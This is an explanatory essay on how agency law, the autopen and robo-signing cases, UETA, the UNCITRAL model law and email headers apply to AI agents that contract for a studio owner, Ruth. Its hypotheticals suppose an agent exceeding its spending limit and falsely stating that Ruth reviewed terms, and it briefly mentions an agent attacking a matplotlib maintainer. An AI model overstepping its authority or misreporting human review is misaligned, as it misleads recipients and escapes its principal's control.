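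*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law mainly to identify problems. Kolt imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The example raises the questions of whether the agent may use any platform and when it must come back for consent. Agency law has long dealt with such questions about discretion, loyalty and principals who know less than their agents. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties will work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure, partly to make agents' activities more visible.

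Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying agency law directly. They instead turn it into engineering requirements, treating it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. To limit an agent's authority, they rely largely on APIs, the defined interfaces through which programs send each other requests. If Ruth's payment system refused any order above her limit, her agent could not overspend through it, however the agent interpreted her instructions. The agent could still email a promise to pay, so the supplier's question would remain. Their earlier article shows why they don't rely on penalties. A human agent who spends $150 on postage with permission to spend $100 may have to cover the extra $50, but software has no money to do so.

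*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper written for a machine-learning conference, takes the most sceptical view. Agency law assumes one agent with undivided loyalty to the principal, but an AI agent follows rules from the user, the product's developer, the company that trained the model and the company that hosts it, and these rules can conflict. On this view, the legal agent, if there is one, is the business that deploys the software. In the paper's invented example, a literary agency called LitAI uses software to pitch a new author's book to publishers, and LitAI would be the author's agent. Under the paper's account, there is no agency relationship when a coding tool updates your blog under your own name.

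None of these positions requires software to be a legal person, and they differ mostly over how much the old rules can help. The objection about loyalty matters little for a recipient, because apparent authority depends on what the principal did and what the recipient reasonably believed, and divided loyalties inside the software change neither. The analogy to human agents is weaker for actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably believes. Instead of asking what a program believes, a court could ask how a reasonable person in its position would have read the instructions. Section 2.02 already uses that test when a human agent knows of no special meaning.

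### The €4,000 renewal in four versions

Suppose Ruth's limit was €5,000 in the first version below and €3,000 in the other three.

| What happened | Does the renewal bind Ruth? | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stayed within her limit | Yes | Settled for a human assistant, and a short step for software |
| It went over, and the supplier did not know | Probably | Well supported for a human assistant, an inference for software |
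| It went over, and the email carried the line "No human reviewed this message" | Unclear | Inference |
| It went over, and Ruth kept the benefit | Yes, if she knew the material facts or knowingly went ahead without them | Settled for a human assistant, an inference for software |

If the acceptance was within Ruth's limit, a human assistant with these instructions would have had actual authority to send it, even though Ruth never saw the email. If the assistant was software, a court could reach the same result by treating the acceptance as Ruth's own message, sent with a tool she had set up for that purpose.

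If a human office manager had accepted a renewal over the limit, and the supplier did not know about the limit, the Edison case would help the supplier, provided managers in that position normally renew such contracts. A private €3,000 cap would concern only Ruth and her manager.

The outcome here is less certain because the agent is software. Ruth could cite the railcar case and argue that access to her mailbox gave the agent no more authority than Arillotta's address gave him. But CSX knew it was dealing with Arillotta and misjudged his authority, whereas Ruth's supplier received an acceptance from her own address, in her name, and had no idea that anyone else was involved. If the agent counts as a tool, the outcome depends on what the supplier could reasonably take the message to mean, and it could reasonably take a clear acceptance at an ordinary price as Ruth's agreement. The supplier's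 case would be weaker if the price was absurd or the email looked odd, because the supplier should then have suspected a mistake.

If the agent exceeds its limit and its email is marked "No human reviewed this message", the supplier still can't tell what Ruth's limit is, because the same line would be true in the first version, where the agent had full authority. A supplier who had received ten such emails from her, all of which she honoured, could reasonably trust the eleventh. For a first renewal on unusual terms, the supplier would have good reason to telephone her after reading the line, and a court might hold that relying on the email without a call was unreasonable. "This agent may accept renewals up to €3,000" would be far more useful, because the supplier would then know that €4,000 was too much.

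If the supplier loses, it may have nobody else to sue. A human assistant would have warranted their authority and might have to pay, but the program can't give a warranty. A company that deployed the agent as its own service might be liable instead, along the lines of LitAI, but that is a guess. The supplier's safest course is to ask Ruth to confirm before starting work.

The renewal is over the limit, but Ruth finds the email that evening, reads the terms and lets her studio use the service for two months. If a human assistant had sent the email, she would have ratified the renewal. Her conduct fits a case-law test in the notes to Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a California jury instruction, which asks whether the conduct makes sense only if the person meant to adopt the deal. She might not be bound if she had some other right to the service, for instance because the old contract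 still had two months to run.

The result could change if she had read only the agent's summary, "Supplier renewed, €4,000", and the summary left out a twelve-month notice period. The notice period is probably a material fact, and if she did not know anything was missing, she has not ratified the renewal. If she knew the summary was incomplete and told the agent "fine, whatever it says", the exception for knowing ignorance would probably apply, and the notice period would bind her too.

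If Ruth ratified the contract, she would also take on the legal consequences of whatever the agent told the supplier to get its agreement. DeMott cites this rule from the comments to section 4.07. If the agent had written "Ruth has personally checked these terms" and the supplier agreed because of it, Ruth could not keep the contract and avoid responsibility for that statement.

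## The autopen and robo-signing: a signature without the signer's attention

An autopen is a machine that holds a pen and reproduces a person's signature. American presidents have had one since about Harry Truman's time. An autopen signature looks like the president's own, with nothing like the "p.p." a secretary writes to show that someone else held the pen. After Joe Biden left office, his opponents argued that aides had used the machine for decisions he never made. Employees of American mortgage companies had caused a different problem about fifteen years earlier by signing court papers themselves, under their own names, and swearing to knowledge of files they had not read.

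### The 2005 opinion

In 2005 the White House asked the Justice Department whether a president who had decided to approve a bill could have a subordinate put his signature on it. The Constitution says "If he approve he shall sign it", but a president may be away from Washington when a bill has to take effect at once to prevent a government shutdown. *Whether the President May Sign a Bill...* (2005), a formal opinion from the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concludes that the president may have a subordinate do this.

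The lawyers began with the meaning of "sign". When the framers wrote the Constitution, English and American courts had long accepted that people could sign a document by having someone else write their name. In 1701, for example, England's chief justice held that if a man told another person to endorse a bill of exchange for him, the law would treat the endorsement as his own. In ordinary business, people could also let the other person decide whether to sign. The lawyers reasoned that if people could delegate both the decision and the signing, they could also delegate the signing alone.

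A president cannot let someone else decide whether to sign a bill. An attorney general in 1855 compared this decision to a senator's vote, which nobody else can cast. The 2005 opinion accepts this limit but treats the signature as separate from the decision. Once the president has decided to sign, the aide who runs the autopen performs a "ministerial" task, one that involves no judgement, and the president has legally signed the bill.

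The older advice behind this opinion came with conditions. In 1824 Attorney General William Wirt let a Treasury Secretary who was too ill to write use a stamp, assuming he could still see each paper and nobody could substitute the wrong one. In 1917 an acting attorney general let the Farm Loan Commissioner have his signature engraved on bond certificates, provided he first satisfied himself that the certificate's statements were true. The department advised in 1926 that the records should show that the president had personally chosen each postmaster whose commission carried a printed signature. In 1954 it suggested that the president could sign one memorandum listing new US marshals by name, and staff could then put his facsimile signature on all their commissions.

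Under the old common law, someone with no formal authority could sign for another person only in that person's presence. The 2005 opinion accepts a specific instruction instead. An autopen signature therefore shows only that someone ran the machine, and anyone who wants to know whether the president made the decision has to look for evidence of the instruction.

The opinion concerns bills, and the rules for pardons are even looser. PolitiFact cites a 1929 Justice Department memo under which a pardon can bear a facsimile signature instead of an autograph if the official in charge of the records certifies that the president issued it. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that the Constitution does not require commutations to be documented in writing.

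### How Biden's staff recorded his decisions

In December 2024 Biden commuted the sentences of roughly 1,500 people and pardoned 39 others. He commuted another 2,490 sentences on 17 January 2025 and pardoned several members of his family two days later, just before he left office. Staff used the autopen for many of these grants.

Biden told the New York Times in July 2025 that he had made every decision himself. *Biden defends frequent autopen use at end of term* (Axios, 2025) reports that he used the autopen because so many people were involved. But he had not gone through the large batches name by name. He said he had approved the categories and the standards for choosing people, according to *'They're liars': Biden blasts Trump, GOP over autopen criticism* (Oppenheim, ABC News, 2025). So by his own account, he approved most of the individuals in advance, through those categories and standards.

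The Times also described the paperwork, in a passage quoted by Senator Cruz's office (2025) in a letter urging the attorney general to keep investigating. Stef Feldman, the White House staff secretary, managed the autopen and wanted written confirmation of Biden's spoken instructions before anyone used it. Assistants to his senior advisers wrote these confirmations, which staff called "blurbs", without having been in the room with him. After Biden approved the standards, the Bureau of Prisons kept sending new information about inmates, and the list changed slightly. Staff waited and ran the final version through the autopen instead of asking him to sign each revision.

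Feldman did not always receive evidence of Biden's approval when somebody asked her to run the autopen. Fox News quotes an email in which she reportedly asked, about an executive order, "When did we get [Biden's] approval of this?" Each side can cite the email, because the request came without that evidence but she checked.

The family pardons of 19 January have the weakest paper trail. Rosa Po, an adviser to Biden's chief of staff Jeffrey Zients, emailed Zients a summary of a meeting about the pardons. According to the Denver Gazette (2025), she added that she would then reply in his name, approving the use of the autopen. The Trump White House called this impersonation. The New York Sun's *Oversight Committee Calls on DOJ To Investigate Legitimacy of Biden Pardons* reports that, by the House Oversight Committee's own account, Zients had approved verbally. If so, Po was acting more like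 a secretary typing up the boss's answer. The committee's more serious complaint is that Zients did not confirm with Biden that he had granted the pardons. Biden maintains that he did.

### The House report and the reply

The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee interviewed 14 former aides and officials and published its report in October 2025. It alleged that aides had concealed Biden's mental decline and exercised presidential authority without his direct authorisation, and it reported serious gaps in the records of what he had approved (House Oversight Committee, 2025). The committee deemed void all autopen actions without "proper, corresponding, contemporaneous, written approval traceable to the president's own consent" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

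House Oversight Democrats (2025) replied in a memo the same day that no witness could name an executive order, memorandum or grant of clemency that staff had issued by autopen without Biden's knowledge or authorisation. Zients had testified that the decisions on pardons followed "many, many meetings". In the Associated Press article *Republicans unveil report advancing contested claims suggesting White House officials enacted policies*, Brown and Cappelletti (2025) found no concrete instance in the report of a policy enacted without Biden's knowledge.

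The gaps are a fair reason to investigate but weak evidence that somebody else made the decisions, because the same gaps would appear if Biden gave an instruction aloud and nobody wrote it down properly. The testimony supports Biden, though the aides were defending their own conduct and three witnesses invoked their right not to incriminate themselves. The committee's test is also stricter than existing law. Recording each approval in writing is good practice, and the 1926 advice called for it, but the 2024 appeals ruling did not make clemency depend on a written record.

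The parties also disagree about pardons by category. The Democrats' memo points to Donald Trump's pardon of more than 1,500 people convicted over the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, which he issued as a group because going case by case would be "very, very cumbersome". Cruz accepts that presidents may pardon whole categories, as Lincoln, Ford and Carter did, but argues that those presidents debated the criteria publicly and issued proclamations that were unquestionably theirs. The distinction has some merit, because a president who pardons a described class by proclamation has approved the words that take legal effect, whereas Biden approved standards that officials then turned into lists of names. Biden's method leaves more room for error between what the president approved and what was issued, though that doesn't make the lists invalid, and Trump's officials also had to work out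 who fit his description.

In November 2025, several of Trump's pardons appeared online with identical signatures, which the administration attributed to a technical error. A Democrat on the committee demanded an investigation, using the Republicans' arguments about Biden. The committee's Republicans called Trump's potential use of an electronic signature legitimate. Fortune reports that legal experts thought the autopen did not affect whether the pardons were valid.

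### What came of the dispute

Trump had ordered an investigation in June 2025, and after the House report Attorney General Pam Bondi confirmed that she was reviewing the pardons (Axios, *AG Pam Bondi reviewing Biden pardons signed by autopen*, 2025). In early December, Trump declared Biden's autopen actions void.

The criminal investigation seems to have stalled, though accounts of its status conflict. In March 2026 a source told CBS News that federal prosecutors had dropped the case because they never found a "legal hook" (*Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*). A senior Justice Department official told CNN that the case was still open and that its target was aides who may have used the machine beyond what Biden authorised (Rabinowitz and Reid, *Justice Department autopen investigation isn’t over yet, official says*). The official did not think that "smart people in the room"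 doubted a president's power to use an autopen for pardons, so the investigators were also relying on the distinction in the 2005 opinion.

Trump's declaration has had little practical effect. In a hostile opinion piece from June, *How Bulletproof Are Joe Biden’s Pardons?*, Green (2026) complains that the government had not re-arrested anyone and that no court had ruled on the matter. If prosecutors charged someone Biden had pardoned, they would have to prove that Biden did not authorise the pardon, the law professor Brian Kalt told PolitiFact. Poor records would then hurt the government's case, since the lack of any record of Biden's consent would not be enough to win.

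The loose process caused trouble for the officials who had to carry out the grants. *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, August 2026) reports on internal emails in which Justice Department staff struggled to interpret and correct the grants.

### Affidavits that nobody had read

In roughly half of American states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. If the borrower raises no real dispute about the facts, the judge can decide the case from written evidence. The lender's main evidence is then an affidavit, a written statement that an employee swears to before a notary. Because the affidavit replaces testimony in court, the employee must have personal knowledge of the facts, usually from reviewing the loan records.

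Jeffrey Stephan led a team at the lender GMAC Mortgage that signed these papers. He testified in December 2009 that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which in an eight-hour day leaves about a minute for each if he did nothing else. Questioned again in June 2010 for a case in Maine, he said that he checked some of the figures against a computer system but did not read the whole affidavit or look at its attachments. He also did not sign in front of the notary. Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank testified that she signed about 750 documents a week and spent no more than 30 seconds on each. That adds up to at most about six hours a week, so the volume alone does not explain the haste. Newspapers called the practice "robo-signing".

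The judge had already ruled against the Maine borrower, Nicolle Bradbury, on the main part of her case, relying on Stephan's affidavit. In September 2010 he set that ruling aside, found that GMAC had submitted the affidavit in bad faith and ordered the company to pay her legal costs. In 2006 a Florida court had penalised GMAC over a similar affidavit. Maine's highest court condemned the practice in 2011 but upheld the judge's refusal to hold GMAC in contempt.

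GMAC, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase suspended foreclosures in many states in the autumn of 2010, and the attorneys general of all fifty states opened a joint investigation. In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Most of the money went to relief such as reduced loan balances, and people who had lost their homes received roughly $1,500 each. The settlement also covered many other abuses, so the total does not measure the harm from the false affidavits alone. Lenders argued that most of the borrowers were in default, and they often refiled the same cases with new affidavits.

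Lorraine Brown, who ran the mortgage-document company DocX, received one of the few prison sentences, a five-year term. Her staff had signed other people's names on hundreds of thousands of documents. Stephan, by contrast, signed his own name and had authority to sign for GMAC, so neither a handwriting expert nor a check of his authority would have found anything wrong with his affidavits. The borrower's lawyer exposed the problem by questioning him under oath about how he worked.

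Under the 1917 advice, the Farm Loan Commissioner could have his signature engraved, but he still had to do the checking himself. Stephan signed personally but left most of the checking to others.

### Signing by software

An agent that can sign with its principal's private key is in much the same position as an aide with an autopen.

The 1954 memorandum suggests a practical way to approve many documents at once. Suppose Ruth, the studio owner, has twelve supplier contracts to renew. Her agent could show her the final version of each, and she could sign a single list of their hashes, so that any later change to a contract could be detected. Biden's staff could likewise have had him sign the final list of names. His signature would have settled whether he approved that version, but not whether he had read all 2,490 names.

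The comparison with the presidency is limited because Ruth can delegate the decision as well as the signature, as she does with her €5,000 limit. When she does, the agent should tell suppliers that she set a limit and the agent chose the renewal, because a signature in her name without that explanation would suggest she was more involved than she was.

Robo-signing is a closer warning than the autopen for an agent that adds "Ruth has read and approved these terms" to everything it sends. Software can add that sentence to any number of messages, whereas Stephan had to sign by hand 10,000 times a month. Requiring Ruth to press a button first would help only if she didn't start approving prompts as quickly as he signed affidavits. The 2012 settlement required people who signed affidavits to review the records themselves, and it barred servicers from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged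 haste.

A false statement of review can also leave the recipient worse off than no statement would. The Maine judge accepted Stephan's affidavit in place of a witness whom Bradbury's lawyer could have questioned. A supplier might call Ruth before starting work on a renewal, but has little reason to if the renewal says she personally checked the terms.

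## Contract statutes: agreements that no human reviewed

Companies let their computers trade with each other long before language models existed. A carmaker's stock system could detect that parts were running low and send an order, and the supplier's system could confirm it and arrange the shipment, with no one on either side reading anything. Courts traditionally look for two parties who meant to agree, so they might have refused to enforce such deals. Legislators dealt with this in the 1990s by making human review unnecessary, and their rules now cover much of what an AI agent does for a business.

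### The American act

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)* (UETA), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for states to enact. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to records "without review or action by an individual". In an "automated transaction", at least one party's acts or records are not reviewed by an individual "in the ordinary course". Buying a book from a website qualifies because the shop's machine takes the order.

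These definitions depend on whether a person reviews the transaction, but the Act mostly gives the same result either way. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. So if Ruth, the studio owner, never opens her agent's acceptance of the €4,000 renewal, she can't escape the contract on that ground alone. But the section provides only that a contract "may be formed". Ordinary contract law still determines whether the messages amount to an offer and an acceptance, and what the terms are.

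Section 9 deals with attribution, which means treating a record as a particular person's act. In the commentary's examples, a purchase order with the buyer's name on it is the buyer's act whether the buyer types the name, an employee types it with the buyer's authority, or the buyer's computer issues the order because stock has fallen to a preset level. The buyer may have seen only the order they typed.

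A supplier can prove attribution "in any manner". PINs, cryptographic keys and even the line that a fax machine prints at the top of a page can help show whose system sent an order, and a strong security procedure can counter a claim that a hacker sent it. None of this evidence shows that a person read the order before it was sent.

In the commentary's examples, the employee has authority and the computer places orders "within particular parameters", so neither example covers an agent that accepts €4,000 when its limit is €3,000. UETA leaves that case largely to other law, including the rules on apparent authority.

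The drafters assumed that programs would act only within preset instructions, but they expected that AI might let software learn from experience and devise new instructions during the Act's lifetime. They left courts free to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly.

UETA applies only to business, commercial and governmental transactions between parties who have agreed to deal electronically. A court can infer that agreement from their conduct. UETA would not cover Ruth's dinner invitation, her agent's reply to a critic, or the attack on the matplotlib maintainer.

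### Mistakes under section 10

Human review matters more when an order contains a mistake. Section 10 covers changes and errors in messages between the parties and provides two ways to avoid their effects.

One rule applies when the parties agreed to use a security procedure to catch errors. If only one party followed it, and the other would have caught the error by following it too, the party who followed it can avoid the effect of the mistaken message.

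The other way out of a contract protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a customer who types the wrong quantity into a web shop. The customer can avoid the order if the shop's system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. They must tell the shop promptly after discovering the error, take reasonable steps to return whatever arrived, and not have used or benefited from it. The shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions, but it can keep the right from applying by showing a confirmation screen that lists the whole order and gives the customer a chance to correct it.

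In all other cases, the outcome depends on the parties' contract and the general law of mistake.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a guide to the law on shopping agents, says users may be able to avoid purchases that an agent made for them if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. That is broader than the text of section 10, which covers an individual's own error in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". The commentary classes a mistake by the electronic agent itself as a "system error", to which the protection does not apply. A shopper whose own agent buys the wrong shoes therefore can't use this protection against the shop. The broader reading is more plausible if the shop runs the assistant, because a customer who gives it the wrong size is then dealing with the shop's agent.

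Even so, the rule gives companies a reason to ask before buying. The Future of Privacy Forum cites it when explaining why many shopping agents still do not operate fully independently. A confirmation screen that shows the complete order comes close to specific approval. But UETA does not create a mark that a seller could use to check whether the buyer's agent had shown the buyer such a screen.

### The United Nations model law

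UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works to harmonise trade law between countries, approved a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The model law is a template countries can enact with or without changes. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide explaining the drafters' choices.

The Model Law defines an automated system as a computer system capable of acting "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The drafters included "necessary" so that a system would still count as automated even if a person oversaw it. The definition depends on what the system can do, so Ruth's agent is an automated system even on days when she approves every email. UETA's definition is less clear. If she reads and approves a renewal before the agent sends it, the agent has arguably not acted "without review", and she has used it to send her own message.

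Article 5 provides that a contract cannot be denied validity "on the sole ground" that no natural person reviewed or intervened in its formation. Validity can still be denied on other grounds, and the guide's example is a contract that requires human involvement in an action. A supplier who cares about review can therefore ask for a contract term that requires it. If Ruth's framework agreement requires a named person to confirm any renewal above €3,000, Article 5 would not make an unconfirmed acceptance valid.

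Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's acts, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the act is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Attribution does not require the user to know about each operation, and an unexpected result alone does not prevent it.

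The drafters wanted Article 7 to link each output to a person, so that nobody treats the software as a party to the contract. The article does not establish who is liable, authenticate messages or replace agency law. Ruth probably rents her agent from a company that runs it on its own servers, but the supplier could still attribute the renewal to her. Any claim she has against the company that runs the agent is separate.

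#### Unexpected actions

Article 8 gives the user of a system a way out when the system does something surprising. The other party cannot rely on the action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

Both conditions must be met, so Ruth's surprise alone does not excuse her. A court would judge what she could have expected based on the type of transaction, trade custom and her past dealings with the supplier. The guide records a view from the negotiations that an action counts as unexpected only if the party, knowing of it from the start, would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms. Under that view, the agent paying €4,100 when Ruth would have haggled for €4,000 probably doesn't count as unexpected.

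The article covers software that works as designed but produces a strange result, as well as programming faults, transmission errors and outside interference. It doesn't settle who has to prove what, and the parties can agree on a different rule. The text appears in square brackets to show that countries can choose whether to adopt it, because some drafters thought ordinary contract law could already handle unexpected outputs and that a special rule might interfere with it.

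#### Disclosure and adoption

The Model Law does not require a party to tell the other side that a system is acting. The drafters considered such a duty but dropped it because they did not want different rules for contracts made with and without human involvement. Article 9 preserves any disclosure duty in other laws, along with the consequences of giving false or incomplete information. The guide's examples of what such duties might cover are who deployed the system, whether a person is dealing with a system, its operating logs and any malfunctions. The examples do not include whether somebody reviewed a particular act.

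No country is confirmed to have enacted this model law so far. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of adoptions, dated 1 September, has no column for it, so the overview neither shows nor rules out an enactment. Kern's *From Code to Consent*, a review of the Model Law published in 2026, had no case studies of national adoption to draw on. Adoption takes time. UNCITRAL's model law on electronic commerce dates from 1996, and more than 90 states had enacted it by 2024. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth has drafted its own model law on digital trade to help its members adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, including the one Kern reviewed.

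National laws differ. Kern reports that most German legal writers treat AI as its user's tool, whereas the United Arab Emirates has passed a law that gives legal capacity to "modern technological means" and makes the business owner responsible for what that technology does. Kern also expects uneven results if some countries enact Article 8 and others leave it out. Businesses can write the Model Law's rules into their own contracts without waiting for legislation.

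### Draft terms for businesses

The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, is working with UNCITRAL on contract terms for this purpose. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft dated 28 May 2026 that the institute's governing bodies have not approved. Two businesses could put the terms in a framework agreement, or an online marketplace could put them in its rules for users.

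Under one term, neither side may challenge a contract "solely on the basis" that a system acted without supervision or intervention by an authorised human. The drafters acknowledge that a contract term can't decide whether a contract is legally valid. The parties can only promise not to raise the lack of human supervision or intervention as an argument, and they keep every other objection.

The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome" for the parties to choose from. Suppose Ruth tells her agent to order 100 presentation boxes for her studio at €12 each, and it orders 1,000. The bill is €12,000 instead of €1,200, and who pays could depend on which definition the parties chose.

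| An outcome is unexpected if it... | Does the order for 1,000 boxes qualify? |
|---|---|
| falls outside the parameters or purposes set in the contract | Yes if the contract caps each order at 500, no if it sets no relevant limit |
| was not reasonable for the parties to expect, given the type of system and its permitted uses | Probably, if Ruth has always ordered about 100. Probably not, if her orders range from 50 to 2,000 |
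| deviates from parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract | Yes, if Ruth set the quantity at 100 |

The supplier can check a cap in the contract and judge from past orders what was reasonable to expect, but it can't see what Ruth told her agent. If the parties choose the definition based on the user's settings, Ruth could get out of the order using evidence that only she holds. The supplier should therefore ask for a record that she can't alter afterwards, such as a hash of her settings sent before the agent starts ordering. The draft includes a term in which each party warrants that its settings match the contract, but that warranty would not show what the settings were.

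By default, the party using the system bears the legal effects of the system's actions. The draft offers four ways to treat unexpected outcomes. Under the first, Ruth is automatically released from the order. Under the second, she is released only if she gives prompt notice. The third is more flexible and lets her either reject or accept the order, again with prompt notice. This resembles ratification, and the notice requirement limits how long she can wait to see whether the price of boxes rises. The fourth is the weakest. It lets her object and ask the supplier to review the order with her, but she is released only if the supplier agrees.

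The institute has already adopted separate model rules for legislators, published in 2025, on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner describe these rules as much broader than the UN text, because they also cover the contract under which a company supplies the assistant to the consumer. That contract matters for review because the supplier largely decides whether the assistant can ask for the consumer's approval before buying. The two drafters caution that the business terms would need changes before being used with consumers, because the law protects consumers against unfair terms.

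### Would a "not reviewed" mark help Ruth?

UETA's commentary uses the same quantities to distinguish a "change" from an "error". It is a change if a buyer's message orders 100 widgets and the buyer's system turns it into 1,000, and an error if the buyer types 1,000 by accident. Ruth's case is closer to a change, although her agent misread an instruction rather than garbling a finished order.

Ruth can't use the protection for individuals who make a mistake when dealing with another party's electronic agent, because her own agent made the mistake. If the supplier had agreed to telephone her about any order above 500 boxes and didn't, she could probably avoid the order, since the call would have revealed the mistake. Otherwise she must rely on the law of mistake. American courts may release a party from a contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, but not if the mistaken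 party bore the risk of it. The supplier would argue that Ruth took that risk when she let software place orders that she didn't review.

In a country that had enacted Article 8 of the UN text, the outcome would also depend on what the supplier should have known. Ruth could not reasonably have expected 1,000 boxes after asking for 100, unless she knew that her agent had got quantities wrong before. The supplier should find a tenfold order odd if she has bought 100 boxes every quarter for three years, but it has no reason to if she is a new customer.

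Suppose the order carried the line "No human reviewed this order". UETA, the Model Law and the European draft do not address such a line, so its effect has to be inferred.

For a new customer, the mark should change very little, because a correct order placed under advance approval would carry the same mark. If the mark alone put the supplier on notice, Ruth could add it to every order and back out of any purchase she regretted. Suppliers would then refuse marked orders, which would bring back the human review that Article 5 was meant to make unnecessary.

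The mark matters more when the order already looks strange. If a regular customer sends an unmarked order for ten times the usual amount, the supplier might assume that she is planning a big launch and chose the figure herself. If the order is marked, the supplier knows that nobody at the studio checked the number before it went out, and a phone call costs far less than making 900 unwanted boxes. A court could therefore reasonably find that the supplier ought to have known, even if it would have hesitated over the same order without the mark.

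A mark reading "Ruth has checked this order for 1,000 boxes" would work against Ruth, because she would probably fail the second condition of Article 8. If her agent had added the mark without asking her, she could lose a defence that she would have had without it. As with the €4,000 renewal, a stated limit, such as "This agent may order up to 200 boxes", would help both sides more. Some payment systems let buyers sign such limits.

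This assumes that a person at the supplier reads the mark. If the supplier's software accepts orders automatically, a court has to decide what the supplier "could reasonably be expected to have known" when nobody there looked at the order either. The drafters of the Model Law discussed a rule for establishing the state of mind of someone who acts through an automated system. One suggestion was to consider the system's design and the circumstances in which that person put it into operation, but the drafters left the question to judges. A judge who followed this suggestion might ask whether a sensible supplier would have set its system to hold a tenfold order marked as unreviewed. The supplier could fairly reply that its software wasn't built to find a sentence in the body of an email. It would have a much weaker excuse for ignoring a standard field that any ordering system could read.

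## Email and web headers: naming the author, the sender and the reviewer

Email already has standard fields that any program can read, in a header above the message text. Each line of the header has a name, a colon and a value. The writer's mail program fills in lines such as `To`, `Subject` and `Date`, and the servers that carry the message add more. Most mail programs show the reader a few of these lines and hide the rest behind a menu item such as "Show original", but a supplier's ordering system can read all of them.

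The rules for these header lines come mostly from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers that writes technical standards for the internet. None of the common lines records whether a person reviewed the message, but a few record something similar.

### Author and sender

Since 1977, email has distinguished the author of a message from whoever transmits it. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2024), the current version of the rules, uses `From` for the author, meaning the "person(s) or system(s) responsible for the writing" of the message, and `Sender` for whoever transmits it. If a secretary sends a message for someone else, the secretary's address goes in `Sender` and the other person's goes in `From`. When one person does both, the `Sender` line should not appear, so a missing line means that the author also sent the message.

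Suppose Ruth's agent writes an email and sends it from her account with only her address in `From`. By these definitions, the header means that Ruth wrote the message and sent it herself. Resnick's definition allows a system to be the author, so the agent could instead have its own address and appear in `From` under its own name. Someone could still defend listing only Ruth by arguing that she is "responsible for the writing" of whatever her software produces.

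Engineers on an IETF mailing list discussed how to label email from AI agents in August 2025. One message quotes Adam Sobieski's sketch of a new header line, `From-Agent: assistant`, to go below the usual `From`. Sobieski later called it a "pleasant surprise" that the old `Sender` field might already cover AI agents. Levine (2025), in *Re: Structured Email and AI Agents*, replied that people had been sending mail handled by scripts "forever". The `Sender` field fits an agent that transmits mail for someone but, like "p.p." on a letter, doesn't show whether that person saw what was sent.

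### What the recipient sees

In Microsoft Outlook, whether a recipient can tell that one person sent a message for another depends on settings the recipient doesn't know about. Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* describes two permissions. With "Send on Behalf", the recipient's mail program shows that one person sent the message for another. An older Microsoft help page, *Give Users Send As Permission*, gives the example "Chris on behalf of Michelle". With "Send As", `From` and `Sender` have the same value, and the recipient sees only Michelle.

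Ruth could therefore give her agent its own mailbox and permission to send on her behalf, and her colleague would see "Studio Assistant on behalf of Ruth". She could grant this permission herself, but only an administrator can grant "Send As".

An application can also send mail as anyone in the organisation, through that person's mailbox, if an administrator lets it send with its own credentials. A program can send mail through Outlook without keeping a copy in the sent folder, although an administrator can override this. Without a saved copy, Ruth might learn of a renewal only from the supplier's invoice.

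The "on behalf" wording may also disappear when a message leaves Microsoft's systems. In the forum post *Outlook/O365 "sent on behalf" behaviour*, the user loungebob reports seeing it on internal mail but not on mail sent to Google-hosted accounts. One user's report is weak evidence, and a local setting could have been the cause. Still, mail programs can differ in which header lines they show.

### Mail that no one sent by hand

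The `Auto-Submitted` field marks messages that software sends by itself. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, standardised it partly to prevent loops, in which two holiday responders might answer each other all night. It has three values:

- `auto-generated`, for messages that software starts, such as a nightly report
- `auto-replied`, for automatic answers to a particular message
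- `no`, for a message that a human originated.

If the field has any value except `no`, recipients may assume that nobody submitted the message by hand. Ordinary mail from a person should not include the field, so when it is missing, the recipient can't tell whether a person sent the message or the sender's software doesn't follow the rule.

Moore's example of a holiday responder puts the absent person's name and address in `From` and marks the message `auto-replied`, so software has had an accepted way to write openly in someone's name for more than twenty years. But the absent person wrote the text beforehand, and the program decides only when to send it and to whom. An AI agent also chooses the words, and `auto-replied` doesn't show whether the person or the agent wrote them.

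An early IETF draft defined the field as showing whether someone sent the message "with or without explicit human control". That wording is closer to the question of approval, but it would have been hard to apply, because Ruth's standing limit of €5,000 is a kind of control but hardly explicit control over one email. The final version defines the field more simply, as showing whether a person submitted the message.

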